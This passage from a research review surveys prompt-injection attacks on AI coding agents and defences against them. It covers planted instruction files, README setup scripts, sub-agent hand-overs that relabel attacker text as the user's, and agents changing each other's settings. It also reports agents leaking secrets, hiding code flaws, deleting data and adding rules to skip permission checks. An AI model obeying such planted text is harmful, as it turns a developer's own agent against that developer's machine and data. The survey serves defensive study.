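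| Model | Text of a change or bug report | Instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

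Six of the nine models resisted every attack in ordinary text, but seven obeyed both instruction files. Isbarov and colleagues also gave those seven models identical instructions by both routes. In ten of the 14 comparisons, the model followed the instruction only when it was in a file. This supports the explanation above that part of the gap between AIShellJack and the Nanjing baseline arises because a model's response to an instruction can depend on where it appears.

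The table is also better evidence of progress than the earlier studies. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted instruction files that other Claude and GPT models obeyed in the same workflows, but Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the most capable Gemini model tested, did not resist them. Isbarov and colleagues decline to call this a trend because they tested only two such attacks per model. They also do not know whether training, general ability or the vendor's prompt made the difference.

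In a small check, rewording an attack did not affect whether it succeeded. The researchers had a model write ten paraphrases of each of two attacks and tried them on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every version worked as an instruction file and failed as ordinary text. In AIShellJack, success did depend on the template, but its variants removed parts of the framing, while these paraphrases kept the attacker's whole message.

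### Commands that ran and commands that had an effect

GitInject has a stricter test of success than AIShellJack. For theft, the software checked whether the secret had appeared on GitHub, for example in a public comment. Other attacks tried to make the agent overlook a security flaw in the code under review. These leave no simple trace, so another model judged the reviews and the researchers read every verdict. Claude reported the flaw in a comparison run without the planted instruction file, so the file had stopped Claude from reporting it.

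Four of the 15 successful combinations involved no theft or deception. They made the agent do expensive work, which cost the project's owner about $1.11 per proposed change with Claude Opus 4.7. Such an attack can succeed without the model doing anything that looks forbidden. Without these four, 11 of 19 combinations succeeded.

Real execution matters because an attack's success depends on more than whether the model follows the injected instructions. Isbarov and colleagues adapted three established simulated tests to GitHub automation and compared their predictions with live results in 69 cases, 14 of which were real successes. AgentDojo missed ten of the 14 and predicted eight successes that the live systems blocked. InjecAgent and ToolEmu predicted failure every time, so they missed all 14 successes, but they still agreed with the live results more often than AgentDojo did (79.7% against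 73.9%) because most attacks failed. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the simulated tests, since six of the ten underlying tasks needed files or settings that exist only on a live GitHub machine. The results are therefore good reason for caution about simulated tests of GitHub automation, but weaker evidence about simulation in general.

Live tests can also rule out attacks. One attack worked five times out of five from the project owner's account, but GitHub never started the agent when the attempt came from an outsider's account, so the researchers dropped the attack.

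This experiment also has limits. The researchers changed the trigger in Google's workflow to one that gives the agent access to secrets, an option that Google documents with a security warning. They also left out workflows in which a maintainer must approve each run. Five failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 43%. The results carried over only in part to GitLab and Hugging Face. Two attacks with a Claude instruction file worked every time on both, but on Hugging Face, stealing a token also worked through ordinary text, which had failed on the other two platforms.

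Changing a workflow's settings made the attacks much less successful. Without defences, all nine attacks that arrived through proposed changes worked. Not storing GitHub's access token on the machine reduced that to six without impairing the agent's ordinary reviews. Also limiting the agent's tools and removing instruction files before the review reduced it to two, and the agent still completed four of five ordinary tasks. Restricting automatic reviews to people on a trusted list was the only single defence that stopped all nine, but it removes much of the service's purpose. Isbarov and colleagues reported the attacks to the affected companies before publishing, so some may no longer work.

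### Which entry points researchers have tested

Rule files, READMEs and proposed changes are only some of the places where an agent reads outside text. In *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) reviewed 78 studies and classified the ways outside instructions can reach an agent. These instructions can arrive in repository files, code comments, bug reports, documentation and web pages, or through the protocols that connect agents to external tools. A tool's description can contain an instruction, and its publisher can change the tool's behaviour after the user has approved it.

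The review is more useful as an overview than as a source of attack success rates. Maloyan and Namiot ran no experiments and took most of their figures from three of the 78 sources. In one place, they describe their prominent 85% figure as the share of attacks that compromised at least one major platform, which is not the chance that an attack on a particular product succeeds. They also misreport AIShellJack, giving 84% as its success rate for data theft and 41% for attacks that leave lasting access. Those numbers are the highest and lowest rates across products and projects, and data theft was the least successful category. The review rates Codex as more vulnerable than Gemini CLI, but He and colleagues found the reverse later that year with newer versions.

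In June 2026, the security company Tenet demonstrated "agentjacking", in which hostile text reaches an agent through Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running software. *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) reports an 85% success rate across agents including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* says that agents at more than 100 companies ran Tenet's test code. This makes the demonstration more realistic than a laboratory experiment, but the 85% is Tenet's own figure, and the company sells protection for AI agents. Sentry has since added a content filter, which does not solve the underlying problem that agents treat outside text as commands.

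The other demonstration came from 0DIN, a security team at Mozilla. *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026) describes how an ordinary-looking repository with no malicious code in it could lead an agent to give an attacker control of the developer's computer. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) identifies the agent as Claude Code. Like the AI Now exploit, this is a proof of concept and does not show how often such an attack would work.

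Taken together, the tests cover the entry points unevenly:

| Entry point | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rule or instruction file | Liu and colleagues | 41% to 84% of tests |
| Rule or instruction file | Isbarov and colleagues | Seven of nine models obeyed both attacks |
| README, harmful code visible | He and colleagues | 0 to 7 of 13 objectives |
| README, harmful code disguised | AI Now Institute | Possible on Claude Code and Codex |
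| Text of a proposed change or bug report | Isbarov and colleagues | Three of nine models obeyed at least one attack |
| Error reports from a connected service | Tenet, reported by Muncaster | 85%, company's own figure |

None of these tests measured attacks through web pages or tool descriptions, although coding agents routinely read both.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A real attacker whose first attempt fails can change the text and try again. AIShellJack did not test this, since it ran each attack only once, from a fixed template. He et al. allowed ten attempts, but used attacks from earlier work. GitInject includes a tool that uses a model to refine an attack after each failure, and the researchers used it during development. The reported runs only repeated finished attacks, so the results do not show how much further revision would have achieved against the models that resisted.

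Evidence from other systems suggests that attacks succeed much more often when attackers revise them. Maloyan and Namiot summarize work by Nasr and colleagues on tools that try to detect prompt injections. In earlier reports, attacks got past six of these tools at most 12% of the time, but adaptive attacks did so 78% to 93% of the time. The review is inconsistent here too, as it elsewhere gives a rate above 90% for all 12 defences in that work, but the increase is large by either figure. However, these tools were separate detectors, and a coding agent's model may be harder or easier to mislead.

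In the demonstrations, by contrast, researchers adjust an attack until it works. This shows that the agent is vulnerable, but the final success rate is weak evidence of how much effort an attacker would need. A more informative experiment would give attackers a fixed number of attempts to revise their text against a current version of Claude Code or Codex, and report how many scenarios they had succeeded in after one, ten and a hundred attempts.

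## Experiments on delegation to sub-agents

Claude Code and Codex resisted every attack by He and colleagues when running as single agents. When sub-agents were involved, both products carried out every harmful action in the tests at least once. He and colleagues attribute the difference to the harness, which passes a task to a sub-agent as a message from the user, even when the main agent took that task from a file written by a stranger.

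### How the harness loses provenance

In two Codex runs with GPT-5.5, an attacker's repository contained instructions to start a server that would let outsiders run commands on the machine. This was obvious from the server's code. In one run, the agent worked alone, read the code, recognized the danger and did not start the server. In the other, the main agent passed the same job to a sub-agent, which started the server.

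In the notation introduced earlier, the request entered as tool output, so P(c) = tool. The main agent repeated it in a task description, and the harness put that description into the sub-agent's context as a user message, so H(c, t) = user. The new context had no record that the request came from a file. This is instruction privilege escalation, and the harness itself assigned the wrong label.

Anthropic described this labelling publicly in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), which explains that a sub-agent receives the main agent's instruction as the user message, so its tasks "look fully authorized". A study by He and colleagues measured the consequences. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (2026) describes a similar fault in agent harnesses and a longer-lasting one, in which an attacker's text moves into a memory file that the agent loads in later sessions or in other projects.

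Messages can also get the wrong label without sub-agents. Some harnesses let an agent schedule a prompt for later, or store a goal that the harness repeats until the agent has finished. The harness can present either one to the agent as a user message. He and colleagues tested scheduled tasks on Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, and stored goals on Codex. Each of these four combinations led to all 13 harmful outcomes.

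### Results on six products

The main experiment used the six products, the 13 objectives and the to-do application from the single-agent baseline. Every attack had to begin as tool output, so the researchers could not plant text in files that the harness loads automatically. They allowed up to ten attempts per objective and evidently stopped at the first success. With approval checks off, the attacks reached all 13 objectives on every product, but the number of attempts varied. The counts below follow from the paper's averages per objective:

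| Product and model | Attempts | Attempts with a hand-over | Successes | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 2.1.210, Opus 4.8 | 41 | 13 | 13 | 31.7% |
| Codex 0.138.0, GPT-5.5 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 100% |
| Gemini CLI 0.50.0, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 21 | 14 | 13 | 61.7% |
| Qwen Code 0.21.4, Qwen3.7 Max | 21 | 13 | 13 | 61.7% |
| Kimi 0.36.0, Kimi 3 | 20 | 14 | 13 | 64.9% |
| OpenCode 1.18.1, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18 | 14 | 13 | 72.5% |

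"13 of 13" and "31.7%" describe the same Claude Code runs. The score of 13 counts objectives that the attack reached at least once, while 31.7% is the share of attempts that worked, or 13 out of 41. Repetition turns a modest rate into a perfect score. If each attempt works independently with probability 0.317, the chance of at least one success in ten is

1 − (1 − 0.317)¹⁰ ≈ 97.8%

and the chance of reaching all 13 objectives is 0.978¹³, or about 75%. For a developer who opens a hostile repository once, the rate per attempt is the more useful figure. The perfect score matters for a different reason, which is that no type of harm in the test was beyond the attacker's reach.

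The rates are also rough. Thirteen successes in 13 attempts are compatible with a true rate as low as 77% for Codex, and the 95% Wilson interval for Claude Code runs from about 20% to 47%. He and colleagues also used a different method to cause the hand-over on Claude Code, so its lower rate is not directly comparable with those of the other five products.

Almost all the resistance to the harmful task came before the main agent handed it to a sub-agent. Claude Code's main agent did not pass on the task in 28 of 41 attempts, but whenever it passed the task on, the sub-agent carried it out. Across the six products, sub-agents completed the attack in 78 of 81 hand-overs. The three exceptions were on Gemini CLI, Kimi and OpenCode, where sub-agents sometimes inspected the script and asked for confirmation. In one Claude Code run, the sub-agent warned about deleting the application's database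 and asked whether the user had intended it only after the deletion.

With automatic permission review on, the attacks still reached every objective on the three products that offer it.

An agent that rarely delegates is less exposed to this attack. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports how often agents used sub-agents when the user neither asked for them nor ruled them out. On jobs that involved reviewing many files, Claude Sonnet 5 delegated in 61 of 100 runs and Fable in 44, while Claude Opus 5 and the agents in Codex and Gemini CLI never did. A low delegation rate offers limited protection, because outside text can raise it. According to OpenAI's documentation from June 2026, Codex started sub-agents only when the user explicitly asked, yet text in a repository file led it to delegate in all 13 attempts.

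### A wrong label or a missed inspection

He and colleagues attribute the sub-agents' obedience to the user label, but their limited context may also explain much of the evidence. A sub-agent starts with a fresh context and a short order to run something, so it has less reason than the main agent to open the script first. In the pair of Codex runs, the agent that refused had read the server's code, while the one that obeyed ran it without reading it first.

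In the same study, the researchers also got text from a file into the definition of a custom sub-agent, where it became part of the system prompt and remained after the session ended. When that prompt openly described the harmful action, the attack reached none of its 13 objectives on Claude Code, seven each on Codex and Kimi, eight on Gemini CLI, 11 on Qwen Code and all 13 on OpenCode. When the prompt did not reveal the harm, the attack reached all 13 on every product, with success rates per attempt from 65% to 100%.

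Claude Code therefore refused a visibly harmful order even from the most authoritative position, and obeyed when the harm was not visible. The results for Codex, Qwen Code, Kimi and OpenCode support the other explanation, because openly harmful instructions worked far more often in their system prompts than in a README. On Gemini CLI the difference was small, with eight objectives against seven. Both explanations are probably partly right. A cleaner test would give a sub-agent the same task twice, labelled once as the user's request and once as text from another agent. He and colleagues did not run this test, and apart from the two Codex runs, they did not try the same attack with and without delegation.

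The remedy depends on the main cause of the failures. If it is the label, harnesses need to pass provenance information to the sub-agent along with the task. If it is that sub-agents don't inspect unfamiliar scripts before running them, a rule requiring them to do so would also help, at least against code that a model can read.

### The same task with and without a sub-agent

Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, compared the same task with and without delegation, although they measured wrong answers instead of harmful commands. They wrote 180 fictional facts, each with a question that had two possible answers. For each fact, they put the true record and one or more forgeries in a store of files. Most forgeries had two flaws that a careful reader could notice. They were dated earlier than the record they claimed to correct, and they lacked a catalogue line that every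 genuine record had.

In Claude Code, the main agent was Claude Opus 5 and the weaker sub-agent was Claude Haiku 4.5. In Codex, they were GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra. The main agent either searched the files itself or relied on a sub-agent's report. The table gives the number of facts, out of 180, on which the forgery produced a wrong answer:

| Product and forgery | Main agent alone | Weaker model alone | Main agent with weaker sub-agent | Main agent with equal sub-agent |
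|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, senior archivist's note | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, several forgeries together | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Claude Code, correction notice | 31 | not tested | 128 | not tested |
| Codex, senior archivist's note | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |
| Codex, several forgeries together | 99 | not tested | 122 | not tested |
| Codex, correction notice | 172 | not tested | 180 | not tested |

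A sub-agent as capable as the main agent added almost no errors, and delegation added none when the store held no forgery, so most of the harm came from having a less careful model read the evidence. But the title overstates the finding. When several forgeries appeared together, Claude Code made far fewer errors than Haiku alone, so the stronger main agent still helped. Strong models were also not reliably safe alone, since GPT-5.6 Sol accepted 172 of the 180 correction notices. When Wang and Mannby removed the two flaws from those notices, both products failed nearly every time, with or without a sub-agent. Delegation made a difference only for forgeries that the main agent would have caught and the sub-agent missed.

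When Opus 5 read the combined forgeries itself, it noted their missing provenance in all 180 cases. Claude Code's logs show that Haiku's summaries mentioned the problem in only 96 of 180. The final answer was wrong in 21 of those 96 cases and in 54 of the 84 where the summary omitted the problem. This suggests, but does not prove, that the omissions led to more wrong answers. Wang and Mannby found no clear difference of this kind for the archivist's note.

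The main agent also did less checking when it delegated, averaging 3.2 turns with tools, compared with 6.3 when it read the files itself. Wang and Mannby suggest that an agent that delegates can still verify a claim but no longer has occasion to. This resembles the missed inspection in the Nanjing tests. It would also explain why Wang and Mannby's attack did not carry over to a code repository, where a quick search could check the claim. That failure is an important limit on the result for coding agents.

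The setup was also stricter than ordinary use, because the researchers forced delegation in Claude Code by removing the main agent's file tools, which left it unable to check the record. When they told a main agent to read the record directly, it made no errors in 40 trials. Repeated runs on the same fact disagreed 13% of the time, so small differences between the counts mean little.

A company could avoid much of the problem Wang and Mannby found by giving its sub-agents a model as strong as the main agent's. That would not help in the Codex runs with GPT-5.5, where He and colleagues describe the same model refusing as the main agent but obeying as a sub-agent.

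### Choosing between sub-agents' advice

A main agent with several sub-agents can compare their reports and may catch a bad one. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests how well main agents do this. Its benchmark, TrustFork, contains 1,890 tasks built around risks such as a poisoned add-on or a hostile web page. Each task has four sub-agents, one with a hidden risky goal and three that work for the user. The main agent cannot read or change files itself, so it must decide which sub-agent to believe and which to let act.

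The experiments covered eight models as main agents in OpenCode and some of them in two other harnesses, OpenClaw and Pi, for a total of 16 systems and 27,826 valid runs. Another model scored the runs, and in a sample of 96 it agreed with human experts 92.7% of the time on whether the risky sub-agent had kept control.

When another sub-agent contradicted the risky advice, the main agent still followed it in 72.0% of cases on average across the 16 systems, with a range of 48% to 100%. These rates cover only runs in which a sub-agent objected, and many runs had no objection, so they are not failure rates for all delegated work. Mao and colleagues list 760 runs in which the risky sub-agent kept its authority after being contradicted. In OpenCode, Kimi K2.6 followed the risky advice in every contradicted case, but its runs ended with less damage than those of most other models.

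In tasks where at least one sub-agent gave unsafe advice, consulting all four reduced how often the main agent adopted it from 63.8% to 33.5%, but reduced how often the risk spread to the outcome by only about five percentage points, from 28.6%. The timing of the main agent's change of course mattered more. When all four were consulted and contradicting evidence was available, the risk spread in 13.4% of tasks if the main agent changed course before the first action, and in 56.5% if it did so afterwards.

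One run shows how a sub-agent can end up checking its own work. The user wanted to install a package of hooks, which are scripts that run automatically at set points in a project. The main agent, running MiniMax-M2.5 in Pi, gave the installation to a sub-agent whose hidden goal was to gain authority. That sub-agent installed the package globally, checked only that the files were present and reported success. Other sub-agents later found that the hooks could collect SSH data, but they had read-only access. The main agent never appointed an independent checker, and the malicious package stayed in place.

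The paper classifies a different run as self-checking, although a second sub-agent did the checking. In that run, a GPT-5.6 Luna sub-agent added a rule to the agent's memory to skip permission checks for system directories. Another sub-agent running the same model confirmed that the wording was correct but did not consider whether the rule was safe. The agents later refused to display a protected password file, but the rule remained in memory. The paper's count of 3,712 runs with self-checking may therefore include runs checked by a second copy of the same model.

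Labels showing each sub-agent's model family, which harnesses can display to the main agent, also influenced which sub-agent it chose. When the researchers reversed those labels, the share of tasks in which the main agent obtained the risky response rose from 25.9% to 74.6%. The labels may not account for all of that increase, because the models behind them also changed in the paper's paired examples.

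Mao and colleagues tried three defences with MiniMax-M3 as the main agent. They hid the labels, certified them as genuine, or required a check before any action. The table gives their score for harm at the end of a run, from 0 for a safe outcome to 100 for severe lasting damage:

| Defence | OpenCode | OpenClaw | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 | 16.7 | 20.6 |
| Labels hidden | 18.1 | 14.4 | 22.1 |
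| Labels certified | 24.1 | 16.9 | 23.4 |
| Check before action | 17.3 | 17.7 | 21.6 |

The paper recommends hiding the labels because this improved 20 of the 24 scores, most of which concern how the main agent made its decisions. Hiding the labels reduced final harm in only one of the three harnesses, while certifying them increased it in all three. A genuine label shows which model gave the advice but not whether the advice is safe.

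### Defences that keep provenance

None of the six vendors appears to have replied publicly to the Nanjing study or announced a fix for the fault it describes. The paper tests only one defence, automatic permission review. It mentions no disclosure to the vendors, and Wang and Mannby say they did not notify any.

Anthropic had already built a partial defense into auto mode. The classifier checks each task when the main agent hands it to a sub-agent, and can block it. At that point it is still clear that the agent, not the user, chose the task. Anthropic does not report separately how often this check succeeds. Claude Code now also attaches a notice to sub-agents' reports saying that they do not carry the user's authority, but the notice covers only text returned to the main agent.

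Simple instructions can help prevent errors from false sub-agent reports. In a coding-agent harness, Wang and Mannby found that 15 of 40 answers were wrong without such instructions. Requiring the sub-agent to quote the original record reduced this to three, and warning that the files might be unreliable reduced it to one. The samples are too small to rank the two methods. In separate simulations, five main models repeated a misled sub-agent's error in 751 of 757 cases. They made no errors in 780 trials when they received the original source along with the report.

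Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested a stronger method, in which software outside the model tracks provenance. They started from CaMeL, an existing single-agent defence that uses two models. A planning model sees the user's request but no outside data, and writes a program that fixes which tools the agent may call. A second model processes the outside data and cannot call tools. A hostile file can therefore distort an answer but cannot add a new action.

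The protection can fail when one CaMeL agent instructs another. In a demonstration with GPT-5.2, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack, and the applicant database contained a planted instruction. The database agent and the main agent both treated the instruction as data. The main agent's program then inserted the summary into its request to a notification agent. That agent's planning model treated the whole request as the user's words and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Provenance was lost, as in the Nanjing study, even though every agent here had its own protection.

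Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that the gap is general. If a system has at least two agents and one tool that returns untrusted data, and its agents can use a tool's result in a later request, then some user request will let the untrusted data shape another agent's plan.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, divides each hand-over into an instruction and a set of data values. Only the instruction goes to the receiving agent's planning model. The software that runs the programs tracks the source of every value and rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Outside data can still determine which planned steps the agent takes, but it cannot add new ones.

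The researchers tested five models with 949 attacks each on tasks in office work, banking, Slack and travel. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence, 0.2% with each agent protected separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% amounts to about nine attacks out of 4,745, all of which exploited the gap between agents. The attacks came from a fixed set, and GPT-5.5 resisted them all without any defence, so the experiment is weak evidence about attackers who adapt.

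The loss in task success was larger than the last gain in security. On a separate benchmark of industrial tasks, protecting each agent separately lowered task success by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2. For the two strongest models, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points.

Coding would probably be harder for this method, because a programmer often has to see an error message before deciding what to do next, while CaMeL's planning model must choose the possible steps in advance. The Nanjing task shows a more basic problem. The user wanted the agent to set up an application, and the directions were in the project's README. A harness that never treated text in a file as instructions would block the attack, but it would also block much of the work the user asked for.

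Other designs attach labels to text and carry them from agent to agent. In *Agentic AI Defense* (2026), a label marking text as untrusted stayed attached when one agent sent a message to another, and the software blocked the second agent's critical action. The guarantee does not hold if agents can communicate by a path that the software does not control. *SafeFlow* (2026) also copies labels from message to message and does not let a model's explanation remove them. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) points out that labels are easy to lose when models paraphrase and combine texts, but that treating everything derived from outside text as untrusted could stop much of an agent's useful work.

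*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports that four defences reduced successful injections from 31.2% to 4.2% in a system of six agents. The system does not appear to have been a coding agent, so the result is only indirect evidence of how well the defences would work in products such as Claude Code.

### Defences that narrow a sub-agent's rights

A sub-agent with few rights can do less damage, even if provenance is lost. Dantuluri and Sundi illustrated this in a simulation and also tested the software that enforced the limits. That software, an authorization broker of about 160 lines, checks a signed token before each tool call to see what the sub-agent may do. The researchers made 11 direct attacks on the broker and sent it 200,000 random or altered tokens, and it withstood them all. However, a stolen token worked if the thief could also pose as the sub-agent it belonged to, so the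 scheme depends on identifying each agent reliably. The check took 2.6 microseconds, which is negligible compared with the time a call to a language model takes.

These tests show that the broker enforces its rules, but not that developers can write suitable rules for coding work. A sub-agent whose job is to run a setup script needs permission to run it. In the Nanjing tests, the attack was to run such a script, so a token that allowed the job would also have allowed the attack. Narrower rights would have contained the damage only if they also limited the files, network and accounts that the script could reach.

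*DelegateGuard* (2026) limits which tools a sub-agent can use at each hand-over, as well as the purpose of the work, the kinds of data involved, where results may go and how many further hand-overs can follow. A sub-agent can tighten these limits but never loosen them. The paper reports that agents remained useful in three arrangements of main agent and sub-agents, but it does not claim to solve prompt injection. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a review of such schemes, describes narrowing at every hand-over as an idea shared by a few early proposals, not a settled consensus.

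Existing products restrict sub-agents' rights more crudely. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), which compares the source code of coding agents, found that OpenCode gives sub-agents different tools based on their roles. The planning and exploring sub-agents mostly lack file-editing tools but keep access to the shell. Removing the editing tools does not by itself make a sub-agent read-only, because shell commands can also change files.

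### Parallel sub-agents

None of these experiments tests whether running sub-agents in parallel adds risk beyond delegation itself. Mao and colleagues varied how many sub-agents the main agent consulted, but not whether they ran in parallel. Wang and Mannby changed which model did the reading, and He and colleagues did not vary how many sub-agents ran at once.

Willison (2025) describes a related exploit found by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. An attacker could trick coding agents on the same computer, such as GitHub Copilot and Claude Code, into changing each other's settings to gain more privileges. This could defeat a safeguard that only stops an agent from changing its own settings. The agents need not run at the same time, and neither delegates to the other.

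To isolate the effect of running sub-agents in parallel, researchers would have to give the same sub-agents the same tasks, files and rights, and run them once in sequence and once together. Adding sub-agents would confuse the comparison, because each extra one that reads hostile text gives an attack another chance to succeed, even when they run in sequence. Researchers would look for effects that depend on timing, such as simultaneous actions that each pass a check, or a warning from one sub-agent that arrives after another has acted.

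## Vendors' own tests and outside checks on them

Few academic studies have let an attacker make many attempts against a current coding agent. Anthropic runs such tests before it releases a model and publishes the results in a system card, which describes the model's abilities and its behaviour in safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated July 24, covers coding, computer use and browsing, and compares the model with three earlier ones. The company has an interest in good results, but it also publishes bad ones, such as a browser test without safeguards in which 29.7% of attacks on Claude Mythos 5 succeeded.

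### How the tests work

Each test consists of scenarios in which the agent does an ordinary job and some of the material it reads contains an attacker's instructions. The attack's success rate depends on who writes those instructions, how many attempts the attacker gets, which safeguards are on and what kind of work the agent is doing.

Anthropic warns against relying on fixed lists of attacks. For coding, it uses Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan that improves its attacks through search, reinforcement learning and human insight. Shade's adaptiveness was limited in this test because it trained against earlier models before Anthropic used it on the new ones. The training used the same 40 scenarios that produced the results. A low score for a new model may therefore partly mean that attacks learned on its predecessors no longer work.

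Anthropic argues that its tests are harsher than real life, because a real attacker usually doesn't know the target's exact setup and risks detection with every attempt. This argument is fair for an attack on one company's private systems, but weaker when the attacker plants text in a public package, because anyone can install Claude Code and practise on it in private first.

Anthropic reports both the share of all attack attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The second rate depends on how many attempts the attacker gets, which was 200 per scenario in the coding test. With extended thinking, a setting that lets the model reason at length before it acts, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 0.56% of attempts but at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios.

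"Without safeguards" means that the model was tested with no added defenses. Many of Anthropic's products add probes, which inspect tool results before the model acts on them and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. Auto mode combines the probes with the classifier that reviews the agent's actions. The July card reports coding results with the probes, but it reports results with full auto mode only for the browser.

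How often attacks succeed can depend heavily on the kind of work the agent is doing. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports that in Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, all 200 attack attempts in a coding environment failed. When the model operated a graphical desktop with extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

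### Anthropic's coding results

The July card gives the following figures for coding. Each row without probes covers 8,000 attempts, and so does each row with them:

| Model | Extended thinking | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken | Attempts, with probes | Scenarios, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | On | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 2.09% | 15 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Off | 17.44% | 38 of 40 | 4.11% | 26 of 40 |
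| Claude Sonnet 5 | On | 0.31% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Off | 0.29% | 6 of 40 | 0.13% | 5 of 40 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | On | 0.45% | 8 of 40 | 0.41% | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | On | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Off | 0.41% | 8 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |

Opus 5 did far better than Opus 4.8. With thinking on, successful attempts fell from about 560 to about 45. In coding, Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5, both from June, had slightly lower attack success rates than Opus 5 with thinking on, so Boris Cherny of Anthropic was wrong about coding when he called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" (quoted in Willison, 2026). In the card, Anthropic claims only that Opus 5 is its most robust Opus-class model.

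The attacker broke 13 of the 40 scenarios with Opus 5 and seven with Sonnet 5. Chance can easily produce a gap of that size with so few scenarios, so it is hard to tell whether Opus 5 is really less secure than Sonnet 5.

The apparent regression from 0% for Opus 4.6 to 7.03% for Opus 4.8 is much larger, and it may come from a stronger attacker rather than a weaker model. Shade improves with training, so a later version may break a model that an earlier version could not. The July table leaves out Opus 4.6, so it doesn't show which explanation is right. To find out, Anthropic would have to run the same version of Shade against both models.

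The probes stopped more than half of the otherwise successful attacks on every model except Mythos 5, where the attack success rate barely changed. The attacker broke 11 scenarios with Mythos 5 when the probes were on, compared with eight when they were off. A filter on incoming text is unlikely to have made the model easier to attack, so the increase probably reflects variation between runs.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on an outside benchmark from Gray Swan. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks later, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test included.

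### The Gray Swan benchmark

The Shade results compare Claude models only with each other. To compare its models with other companies' models, Anthropic uses Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, which tests "indirect" attacks, meaning those that arrive in material the agent reads. Gray Swan built it with Anthropic, other model developers, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It replaced an older Gray Swan test on which Claude models had scored close to the maximum for several releases, so their scores no longer showed differences between them.

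The attacks came from people. Building on an earlier public competition, Gray Swan set up 28 new scenarios in coding, computer use and tool use, and asked participants to find attacks on leading models. Success meant an irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, destroying data or making an unintended payment. Anthropic writes that it then removed duplicates and selected 1,130 attacks that worked well across different models. The July card estimates how likely an attacker is to have found a working attack after a given number of attempts:

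| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

Sol, OpenAI's strongest model of that generation, did about as well as its predecessor, while the two other versions did worse. The weaker results matter for delegation because a main agent may hand reading work to a cheaper model, as Sol did to Terra in Wang and Mannby's experiments.

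The comparison between vendors is imperfect. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards but reached its rivals' models through their public services, which may have had safeguards that gave them an advantage. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was at a disadvantage because it was a target in the competition, and the benchmark includes some attacks that were selected because they had already worked on it. Anthropic says that Gemini's result is not directly comparable.

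The benchmark also tests models rather than the products developers use, so the 20.0% for Sol does not measure how often attacks on Codex succeed. AIShellJack showed how much the harness can matter.

One benchmark also does not establish a general ranking. Sonnet 5 had the highest rate of the four Claude models on this benchmark but the lowest in Anthropic's coding test. Mythos 5 came second on this benchmark, but it was about as vulnerable as Opus 4.8 in the browser test without safeguards. Still, the gap between 2.0% and 16.5% is wide, and the uneven safeguards would have narrowed it if they had any effect.

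### From one attempt to fifteen

The benchmark also reports success after a single attempt, which makes it possible to check how risk grows with repetition. For n independent attempts, each with probability p, the formula used earlier for the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Anthropic reports a 0.2% attack success rate for a single attempt on Opus 5. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts would be 1 − 0.998¹⁵, or about 3.0%, but the reported figure is 2.0%.

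Rounding explains part of the difference. A published 0.2% could stand for anything from 0.15% to 0.25%, and the formula then gives between 2.2% and 3.7%. That range still does not reach 2.0%. The gap is clearer for models with higher rates:

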